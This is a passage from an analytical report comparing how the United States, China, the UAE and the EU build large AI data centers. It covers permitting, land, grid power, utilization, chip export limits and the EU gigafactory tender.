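Memphis obtained some benefits in writing. A city ordinance directs a quarter of the property tax from xAI's facilities, up to $100 million, to projects near two of the company's sites. xAI also did not ask for the property tax reductions that the city often grants, which can reach 75 percent. But officials never secured a binding agreement for the plant that xAI promised to build to recycle wastewater for cooling, and the company paused construction with the plant partly built. A local water group says finishing it would cost another $100 million, which is less than three days of Anthropic's payments. The company's president has told officials that work could restart in early 2027.

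A government builder could override local opposition more easily than it could overcome the other constraints. A federal agency that builds for itself can generally ignore local zoning and, if Congress allows it, take land. State legislatures can overrule their cities and counties. For private sites, Congress could limit local powers, as it did for cell towers in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. That law leaves most zoning decisions to local governments but bars them from rejecting a tower over the health effects of its radio emissions if those emissions meet federal limits.

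Special exemptions for AI data centers are much harder to win politically than legally. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, proposed a "Protect American AI Act" that would have let data centers avoid important environmental reviews and given opponents only 90 days to sue. According to Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition*, more than 130 organizations signed a letter against it in less than a day, and a House committee withdrew the bill within hours of receiving the letter. Earthjustice led the campaign and may overstate its part, but at least one Republican, Thomas Massie, also said he would vote no because no industry deserved special treatment. BAAJA's 150-day limit, which applies to every kind of project, did pass, but a special exemption for a government AI site would look more like Baumgartner's bill.

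A public builder could reduce opposition by consulting the neighbors before construction starts. Krystal Polk's family home faces the Southaven power plant. She remembers TVA representatives visiting several times, years earlier, to explain the agency's plans for a nearby gas plant and hear any concerns. She says that no one from xAI came to the door, and that the company's representatives have repeatedly stopped members of her family near their own property to ask what they were doing there.

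## State direction in China and the United Arab Emirates

In China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the government controls most of the decisions that can delay a data center, and opponents have little chance of stopping a project in court. In the United States, a county, a state, a utility or a federal agency can each delay one. China and the UAE both find land and power quickly, but neither makes enough advanced chips, and China has also built many data centers that have too few customers.

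### China's plan to move computing west

In February 2022, China's central planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), and three other agencies launched the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan. Most demand for computing comes from the rich cities near the east coast, while the west has spare land, wind and hydropower. Model training and archive storage can be done far from users, so the planners wanted to move that work west and keep services that must respond within milliseconds near the cities.

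The plan has eight hubs. Three cover the main eastern regions, around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. The other five are Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu, Guizhou, and the area around Chengdu and Chongqing. Within the hubs, the planners marked out ten clusters for large sites. They required at least 65 percent of the rack space to be in use and a power usage effectiveness (PUE) below 1.25 in the east and 1.2 in the west. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives an average PUE of 1.34 for the country's largest facilities at the end of 2025, though that average probably includes sites outside the clusters.

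The central government decides where the hubs go but leaves most of the building to others. Provinces and cities provide land and subsidies and set their own targets. Chongqing's municipal government announced in June 2026 that it wanted access to 100 exaflops of AI computing by 2027. That figure is measured at low precision, unlike those for the US laboratories' supercomputers. Part of the computing would come from Xinjiang, in the far west, where Chongqing encourages companies to build clusters of more than 10,000 chips. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, spends 128 million yuan (about $19 million) a year on its computing industry, including 50 million yuan of vouchers that companies can use to buy computing time, according to Lian (2026).

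State telecom companies own about a third of China's data center capacity, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The largest, China Mobile, has more than 7 GW of AI data centers under contract (China Daily, *Nation's smart computing scale surges*, 2026). But the biggest customer is a private company, TikTok's owner ByteDance, which occupies about a fifth of all capacity and rents nearly all of the space it uses. The state can therefore decide where data centers are built, but how fully they are used depends largely on a handful of private companies.

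### Land, power lines and environmental approval

Land is rarely a serious obstacle in China. The state owns all urban land, and local governments sell long-term rights to use it. They can also take rural land from village collectives for compensation. A city that wants a data center usually both sells the site and approves the building.

State companies run China's grid and plan new lines as part of the country's five-year plans. Everlyn and colleagues report that the national grid companies spent 24 percent more than they had planned in the five years to 2025, and intend to spend 40 percent more than that by 2030, more than $746 billion in total. Provinces bargain over who gets the power, but they can't easily block a line that the central government wants, the way US states often have.

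China has an environmental assessment law, which took effect in 2003 and is in some ways stricter than NEPA. It covers private projects as well as public ones and, unlike NEPA, lets environmental officials reject a project. Developers write a full report for projects likely to do serious harm and a shorter form for those with lighter effects, and register the rest online. Officials have 60 days to rule on a full report and 30 days on a short form, not counting the developer's preparation time. A developer that starts building without approval risks a fine of 1 to 5 percent of the project's total investment, which would be $317 million to $1.6 billion for the $31.7 billion site in the earlier example.

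Chinese law gives opponents of a project much less power than NEPA does, even now that the Supreme Court has narrowed NEPA. Chinese environmental groups can sue polluters, but only state prosecutors can sue a government agency on the public's behalf. Residents who are directly affected can challenge an approval, but the courts answer to the Communist Party. A judge is therefore unlikely to cancel the permit for a data center that the local government wants.

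### How much China has built

By the end of June 2026, China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing, 177 percent more than a year earlier, according to China Daily. This official figure is easier to judge in Nvidia H100s, the unit Epoch AI uses for American sites. An H100 performs about 0.99 x 10^15 calculations a second at 16-bit precision, so if the Chinese government counts at that precision, as seems likely, the sum is:

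```
2,185 x 10^18 / (0.99 x 10^15) = about 2.2 million H100s
```

Colossus 2 in Memphis has the equivalent of about 1.5 million. By this rough measure, China's AI data centers together had about one and a half times the computing power of Colossus 2.

China looks stronger when measured in electric power. Everlyn and colleagues track more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and expect them to have over 24 GW of capacity at the end of 2026, with about 20 GW more scheduled. The facilities include ordinary data centers that host websites and company records. Estimates of Chinese capacity are unusually uncertain, and Everlyn and colleagues note that published figures differ by a factor of 15.

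Capacity figures for individual cities can also combine planned and operating sites. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, puts Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, at about 12.5 GW, up from 1.2 GW in 2025. The 12.5 GW includes planned sites, while the 1.2 GW counts only those in operation, so the tenfold growth has not happened yet.

China's government aims to reach 9,800 exaflops of computing capacity by the end of 2030 and plans to invest 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) in information infrastructure by then. Reaching that target from the June 2026 level requires growth of only about 40 percent a year, so the planners either expect growth to slow sharply or chose a target they could easily beat.

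### Idle data centers and overloaded ones

China has more than 500 AI data centers in use and nearly 400 under construction or planned, and Huxiu cites an estimate of about 30 percent for their average utilization. The estimate comes from a research institute that belongs to Inspur, a server manufacturer. Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent's cloud business, arrived at the same figure by multiplying two averages, according to a second Huxiu article, *警惕算力泡沫* (2026):

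```
0.6 (how fast the chips run) x 0.5 (how fully they are loaded) = 0.3
```

By this calculation, the chips are idle about half the time, not 70 percent of it. The rest of the loss comes from chips running below their rated speed, which happens everywhere. Berg and Ho assumed that chips would reach only 40 percent of their rated speed even in an American training run.

In a third estimate, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, found that Chinese AI data centers offered about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and that customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. About 434,000 chips running all year would supply that many hours, which is too few chips to account for China's official capacity in 2025. The estimate must therefore leave out many chips, perhaps those that the big private clouds keep for themselves, which are probably the busiest.

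Some headlines say that 80 percent of Chinese data centers may be idle, a figure that appeared in a JPMorgan report. The news site Guancha, in *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), objects that this lumps AI sites together with ordinary web hosting. It also distinguishes five things called utilization: whether racks contain equipment, whether the equipment is on, how heavily the chips are used, how much of their computation advances a training run, and whether anyone pays for it. Guancha still concludes that many local AI centers are underused.

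Individual cases support that conclusion. One AI park in western China used less than half its computing capacity over a year and had filled less than 20 percent of the racks in a new hall meant for 100,000 Chinese-made chips. Sinnet, a listed data center company, added a record 26,000 racks in 2025 and lost about 759 million yuan. Only around 60 percent of its rack space was filled.

Meanwhile, the best sites are nearly full. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that hardly any chips in the company's cloud were idle, and the second Huxiu article puts utilization at the leading platforms at 90 to 95 percent. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) quotes Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, who said that surplus and shortage "exist at the same time". Zheng blames mismatches in chip type, time of day and location, since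 customers are in places that lack power rather than places where it is cheap.

Local politics explains much of the waste. Huxiu argues that local governments judge a project by its investment, number of racks and theoretical computing power, while the companies that would use it care about the cost of each hour of work. In 2024, public bodies invited bids for 458 AI computing projects, and one rural county in Shandong planned a 1.5 billion yuan center. Subsidies also attracted investors who knew little about the business. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble in which some major cities lose new data centers to towns and counties. Local politics also decides much of where data centers are built in the United States, but towns there are refusing them.

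### The corrections of 2025 and 2026

China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) reviewed the data center industry in 2025 after three years of rapid building. It barred local governments from taking part in small projects and required developers of new data centers to show a contract for power and a minimum level of use. In 2026 it tightened approval of new large sites and pushed owners of inefficient ones to consolidate. A US regulator would find it hard to impose these rules on private land, although lenders often demand similar evidence of power supply and use before they finance a building.

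The government also wants to sell the spare capacity. A national platform monitors computing across the country and offers more than 2,000 computing products, and the state has built more than 70 high-speed data links between the hubs and major regions, according to People's Daily Online's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). By mid-2026, the national network reached about 70 percent of AI computing resources. He Baohong, chief engineer of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said policy had shifted from building facilities to making sure companies can find and use them.

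Pooling computing capacity across data centers will help with small jobs more than with large ones. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes low use partly to incompatible software, because a program written for one company's chips may not run on another's. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also identifies slow networks as a constraint in its *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026). Guancha points out that 1,000 poorly connected chips can do less useful work than 200 well-tuned ones. Half-empty centers scattered across many counties therefore can't replace one gigawatt-scale cluster for training a model.

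It is too early to tell whether the corrections have worked. The low utilization estimates mostly cover 2025 or the first half of 2026, and Zheng and other speakers still described a serious mismatch in November 2026.

### Chips as China's main limit

Since October 2022, the United States has required licenses to sell the most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to China. The rules also cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so a Chinese company can't get around them by ordering from Taiwan. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older model, but not its Blackwell or Rubin chips.

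China's own factories cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand. Huxiu estimates that SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, can produce about 2.6 million AI chips a year on its best production lines, while demand for Chinese-made AI chips exceeds 4.2 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's AI chip production at 1 to 4 percent of the US level in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. They conclude that China has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make.

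Beijing causes some of the chip shortage itself. To build up domestic chipmakers, it told state-funded data centers in late 2025 to use only Chinese chips. The policy may eventually succeed, but for now it leaves state-backed sites with weaker hardware than private companies can sometimes get.

The best evidence that chips are the main limit is that Chinese companies also build and rent data centers abroad. Investors have committed $49 billion to data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor, about a third of it Chinese, according to Huxiu. Everlyn and colleagues expect large Chinese cloud companies to double their leased overseas capacity between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW. These companies also rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western clouds. Some of that capacity serves foreign customers, but Chinese companies have half-empty data centers and plentiful power at home, so they would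 have much less reason to go abroad if they could buy Nvidia's best chips in China.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, originally planned to cover ten square miles. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States.

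G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the UAE's AI data center project, and its subsidiary Khazna builds the data centers. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW, $30 billion cluster, and G42's partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times.

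The UAE government's main advantage is its control over electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. They estimate that a large data center there typically takes 22 months from approval to running chips, without accounting for the war with Iran. That is only two months less than in the United States, though the gap could be larger if the estimate included earlier planning and land permits.

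Supplying the electricity is harder for a small country. At its full 5 GW, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The same load would be about 1 percent of demand in the United States. An official order can put the campus first in the queue, but the power plants still have to be built.

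The UAE also needs permission from Washington for its chips. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to ship advanced AI chips there, partly because US officials feared China would gain access to them. In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. These would draw about 65 to 80 MW for computing, based on the Blackwell rack figures used earlier for Solstice, which is well under half of what the first two buildings can supply. American companies can get separate licenses for chips they run in the UAE themselves, so a full building would not necessarily be under Emirati control.

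On December 8, 2026, Khazna announced that it had finished those two buildings, which together have 200 MW of computing capacity. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that they were entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other systems. Nearly 19 months after the campus was announced, there was no sign that it was running AI work for customers, whereas Abilene's first buildings were in operation after 16 months. Khazna was also starting to prepare for the next phase and, according to Nagraj (2026) in *UAE–US AI Campus*, was about to deliver a separate 100 MW data center in the emirate of Ajman.

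### War and the choice of site

The war that began in February 2026 showed that data centers in the Gulf are vulnerable to military attack, however quickly they are approved. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map of its supposed location. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and was also a target.

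Six people told Reuters that officials were revising the plan. The first phase would continue with better protection, but the rest of the 5 GW would probably go to several sites around the country, with some buildings underground or inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned but that details were under continuous review. Spreading out the sites would make an attack less damaging, but would also make it harder to use all the chips for one training run.

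Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their financial model to estimate how the war would affect returns on an Emirati data center. If the war delays construction by six months and moderately raises insurance and building costs, returns fall to 1.7 percent below those on an American data center. If it causes a one-year delay and larger cost increases, they fall to 7.8 percent below. The researchers also cite an estimate that insurance against war damage in the Gulf had risen to $5 million for $100 million of cover. At that price, full cover for the $30 billion first phase would cost $1.5 billion.

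### Do these governments outbuild the United States?

China routinely delivers 100 MW data centers in less than a year, and Everlyn and colleagues say the West can't match its building speed or costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want democracies to stay ahead, acknowledge that the Chinese system can override local opposition and direct capital in ways democracies rarely match. But the totals still favor the United States by a wide margin. The Chinese figures in the first and fourth rows below come from Everlyn and colleagues, and the rest come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

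| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| All data centers, end of 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW |
| Share of the world's advanced AI clusters, 2025 | about 75% | 14% |
| AI chip production, 2025 | 100 (index) | 1 to 4 |
| Investment by large technology companies | about $670 billion in 2026 | $20 billion in one quarter of 2026, without ByteDance |
| Electricity generation, 2024 | 100 (index) | nearly 250 |

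If Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu kept up that quarter's spending for a year, they would invest $80 billion, about an eighth of the American figure. Even if China completed all 20 GW of its scheduled data centers today, it would have 44 GW, less than the United States has now.

These figures measure how much each country has built. American companies started with far more capacity and can buy the best chips, so their lead is little evidence of whether US permitting works well or which country's method is faster. A US government with China's powers over land and the grid could probably build faster than it does today, but it could also repeat the mistake of China's local governments, which built data centers where officials wanted them and customers did not. When a private American developer chooses a bad site, its investors and lenders usually lose the money, while in China much of the loss falls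 on local governments and state companies.

The Abu Dhabi campus has less of this problem because OpenAI and Oracle joined before construction. Other governments that want to direct construction could do the same by requiring a committed user before they grant land or power.

China's empty data halls already have power, so they could become useful if Chinese manufacturers make many more good chips or the United States relaxes its export rules. But older halls may lack the cooling and electrical equipment that dense new racks require, so owners would have to rebuild some of them first.

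## The European Union's AI gigafactories

The European Union (EU) is trying to get large AI sites built by promising to be one of their customers. It controls neither land nor power lines, and it cannot order a utility to serve a data center first, as officials in the United Arab Emirates can. Under the EU's program, private consortia would finance, build and run up to seven "AI gigafactories", and public bodies would buy some of the computing time. As of early December 2026, the EU had not chosen any gigafactories, and nobody had started building one under the program.

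### A public customer, not a public owner

In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilize €20 billion for up to five gigafactories. Under a later agreement with the Commission, the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, would help consortia prepare projects that investors would finance, and might also lend to them, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*.

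The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a Luxembourg-based body that pools EU and national money to buy supercomputers, runs the program. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts its EU budget at about €4.1 billion, with matching national contributions. EuroHPC's legal mandate did not cover gigafactories, so national governments amended it through the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). They brought the start date forward to January 20, 2026, so that countries could put leftover pandemic recovery money into the projects. That money had to be used by August 2026, but EuroHPC did not open the competition until July 30, too late to pick a winner before the deadline.

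The competition has two categories, called lots. The sizes and sums below come from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), which measures chips in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The tender requires national governments to contribute at least as much money as the EU.

| | Lot 1, medium | Lot 2, large |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
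| Minimum power for computing, full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, second phase | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

Despite the name, a gigafactory is much smaller than a gigawatt-scale cluster. At the minimum sizes, all seven together would be about as large as one:

```
power:  4 x 120 MW  +  3 x 150 MW   = 930 MW
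chips:  4 x 75,000  +  3 x 100,000  = 600,000 H100 equivalents
```

That is well under half of Colossus 2's 1.5 million. A large gigafactory doesn't have to reach 100,000 until its second phase, probably around 2029, whereas xAI had that many in its first Memphis building in 2024. Consortia may build more than the minimum, and 150 MW would power far more computing with current chips than with H100s, but they would get no extra EU money for exceeding the minimum.

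The consortium pays for construction and equipment. Once the site passes a technical audit, EuroHPC and the national governments pay for computing time at agreed prices over five years. Taxpayers therefore lose little if a consortium fails to build, but the consortium has to raise the money up front. The public contract gives lenders one reason to trust the consortium.

The EU's payments also cannot exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. If computing equipment made up two thirds of the cost of a €5 billion site, as in the earlier estimates for American sites, the EU could pay at most about €570 million. A large project would need to spend €5.9 billion on computing equipment to receive the full €1 billion.

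The EU has firmly committed only to the first phase, about €1 billion across all seven projects. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments are still negotiating. Under the tender, it also depends on EuroHPC having a successor. A consortium must therefore plan for a site three times the size of the one the EU has promised to support. California's rail authority has had a similar problem since 2008, but the problem is milder for a gigafactory because its first phase can operate on its own.

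### How EuroHPC will choose

A bidder needs average yearly revenue above €200 million and experience building and running a data center of at least 5 MW, a thirtieth of what a large gigafactory requires. Independent experts then score each bid on technical quality, financial viability and its effect on European AI. That score makes up half of the final result. The size of the site and the price of computing time make up a quarter each.

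Bidders have to document their control of the land, the state of their planning and environmental approvals, and their agreements with the grid operator. The site and its permits earn at most 8 of the 100 technical points, and the power supply at most another 8. Together, these make up about 3 percent of the final score after later weightings. This seems low, given that Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, find that the time it takes to get power affects a data center's returns more than anything else they modeled. The tender instead relies on a deadline that requires the first phase to be ready within 18 months of signing.

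The program also spreads the sites across countries. According to EuroHPC JU's answers to bidders, it cannot select a project unless the host country has firmly committed its share of the money, and a country owes nothing if none of its projects wins. EuroHPC expects the seven projects to be in at least seven countries. Each government can show voters a site in their own country, but nobody can pool the money to build one cluster large enough to compete with Abilene.

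The Commission and the governments paying for a gigafactory would have some control over it, though less than an owner would. A board of their officials must approve any major change in its ownership or purpose, and any sensitive contract with a foreign user. If a public customer needs one large block of chips to train a model, the consortium is only required to provide it on a "best-efforts basis". The US Department of Energy has a firmer claim on the Lux supercomputer, since it is guaranteed half of the machine, but Lux is much smaller than a gigafactory.

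### Seventy-six expressions of interest and no winner

By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest in the program. According to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*, the Commission then expected to invite formal bids by the end of 2025 and construction to start as early as 2026. EuroHPC later said the invitation would come in February 2026 "or later". It published the invitation at the end of July, with bids due on November 12.

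It has since moved that deadline several times. In October it extended it to December 3, and Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived. That is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit large bids in the last few days. On November 5 EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium projects to February 4, 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Late in November it gave bidders for large projects until December 30 to prepare their proposals. Faster permits would not have prevented either of the November extensions.

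Some contenders are known. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) lists the members of a Spanish consortium for a large project: the national and Catalan governments, the bank Santander, the builder ACS, the telecom company Telefónica and the AI firm Multiverse Computing. Agence Europe lists the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland as the countries taking part in the medium category.

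The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027 and to see construction begin that year. That timetable looks optimistic for the medium projects, whose bids are not due until February. If EuroHPC signs the first contracts in spring 2027, the 18-month limit would end in autumn 2028. The expansion would come later, because a consortium has up to 12 months for it once the second-phase money is available.

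### JUPITER

EuroHPC has a better record with supercomputers. It has deployed 12, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The most relevant is JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in western Germany.

| | JUPITER |
|---|---|
| Site chosen | June 2022 |
| Contract signed | October 2023, with the suppliers Eviden and ParTec |
| Inaugurated | September 2025 |
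| Reached one exaflop on the TOP500 | November 2025 |
| Cost | €273 million for the main contract, about €500 million with several years of operation |
| Power | about 16 MW |

The EU paid half the cost of the JUPITER supercomputer, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia shared the rest. JUPITER took 25 months to go from contract to one exaflop, a year less than Frontier in the United States. It had two advantages over Frontier. Nvidia was already producing the machine's chips when EuroHPC signed the contract, and Jülich housed it in prefabricated modules instead of a conventional building.

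The tender rates JUPITER at about 24,000 H100 equivalents, roughly the size of a medium gigafactory's first phase, so EuroHPC has already managed a project of that size. That experience is much weaker evidence that it can manage the full-size sites, which would need five to ten times as much power. Governments paid for JUPITER, whereas a gigafactory consortium must raise several billion euros from investors who expect a profit.

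### Environmental assessment, planning and grid queues

National, regional or local authorities decide whether to permit each data center in the EU, and no EU agency issues these permits. EU directives set minimum environmental rules, which national parliaments write into law.

The most important of these rules is the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive. Unlike NEPA, it applies to private projects on private land as well as public ones. It has one list of projects that always need a full assessment and a second list of projects that authorities judge case by case. Neither list names data centers, so authorities usually treat them as industrial or urban development, which is on the second list. Authorities normally have 90 days to decide whether a project needs a full assessment. If it does, the public must have at least 30 days to comment. The directive sets no overall deadline for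 finishing the assessment.

Power equipment is more likely than the data halls to trigger a full assessment. The first list includes power plants that burn fuel at a rate of 300 MW or more, which for an efficient gas plant means about 150 MW of electricity. A plant supplying a large gigafactory would be at or near that threshold, and one supplying a gigawatt-scale cluster would be far above it. The list also includes overhead lines of at least 220 kilovolts that are longer than 15 kilometers.

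Like NEPA, the directive mainly requires authorities to study the effects and take them into account. The Habitats Directive is stricter about projects that might harm a protected natural site, which an authority can normally approve only once it is sure that they will not harm the site's integrity. There is an exception for projects of overriding public interest that have no alternative. Residents and environmental groups can challenge decisions under both directives in national courts.

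Despite these common rules, conditions for building data centers vary widely within Europe. In the Carnegie model, Germany is the slowest of ten countries, at 42 months, while Finland, which applies the same directives, ranks among the four most attractive places to build. National planning and the grid probably account for most of the gap. A German municipality often has to adopt a new land use plan before it can permit a large site, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the German grid as one of Europe's most congested. Some developers have reportedly turned to Belgium. France has tried to avoid these obstacles by identifying sites for large AI data centers in advance.

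Data centers use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and a grid shortage led the grid operator to in effect stop accepting new ones around Dublin several years ago. A gigafactory consortium could not wait out such a shortage, because it would have only 18 months to open. Before signing the contract, it would need a site that already had a grid connection or was about to get one.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a regulation to speed up environmental assessments, with binding deadlines, a single contact point for developers and a faster procedure for strategic projects. A separate package on electricity grids proposed time limits for permits and advised grid operators to serve projects that are ready to build before those that only applied earlier. None of these measures adds transformers or power lines by itself. The advice on queues might help the gigafactories most, because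 operators can follow it without waiting for new legislation.

### Europe against one American site

In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appeared to have less computing power than Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana. If they relied on estimates like Epoch AI's, they counted buildings at New Carlisle that Amazon had not yet opened, so the comparison may have been premature. Even so, having only about as much computing power as one American site would show how far behind Europe is. The researchers also estimated that the EU had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025.

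Phillips-Robins and colleagues also compare the gigafactories with Abilene, which received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025, the same month the Commission received its 76 expressions of interest. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 of the chips, and the Commission was still preparing its invitation to bid. Europe has gigawatt-scale plans outside the gigafactory program, including in France, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect them at best to match what the leading companies built years earlier.

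### Is sovereignty worth the price?

Supporters want European companies and governments to be able to run AI in data centers that foreign governments cannot control. *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter from the European AI Forum on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, backs the gigafactories because they would reduce dependence on providers from outside the EU. Those companies have a stake in the outcome because they could benefit from cheaper computing. Nicodemos Damianou, the Cypriot minister for research, made a similar case on behalf of governments, also citing resilience and competitiveness, according to EUbusiness.

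The tender gives this argument some legal support. A company under European control must lead each consortium, staff inside the EU must run the critical systems, and operating data must stay under the law of an EU country. A hospital or ministry that cannot risk a foreign court order for its data would gain protection that an American cloud company may be unable to promise. Because that protection doesn't require the world's largest cluster, it is a better justification for sites of this size than competing with OpenAI.

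*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the chips will still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, but the letters do not bind the US government. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to 17 of the EU's 27 members. The Trump administration dropped the rule, but a later administration could issue another. The tender encourages but does not require consortia to add European chips in the second phase, if competitive ones exist.

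Demand is also uncertain. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), from the European digital policy think tank Open Future, describes the public contribution as guaranteed demand. Public bodies can pay for at most about a third of the computing equipment, so a gigafactory needs other large customers. The tender allows American cloud companies to be those customers and exempts the services they sell from most of the sovereignty rules, although the consortium must still screen their users. A site could therefore meet every condition while much of its computing time went to an American company's customers. Without them, it might sit half empty, like the data halls that local governments built in China. EuroHPC reduces that risk by asking bidders for evidence of customers and having financial experts check their business plans.

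In 2024, before the gigafactory program began, the European Court of Auditors found that the Commission and national governments coordinated their AI efforts poorly and that EU investment was not keeping pace with global leaders. The program does bring 18 governments into one joint purchase, but coordinating them takes time, and they received two extra months to approve their budgets.

Faster construction might be worth as much to a developer as the public money. Cutting Germany's 42-month timeline to the American 24 months would be worth about $1.2 billion to a 150 MW gigafactory, if the earlier estimate of the loss from a year's delay scales with size and holds in Europe. That is roughly the most the EU would pay a large project over both phases, and more than it would pay most projects.
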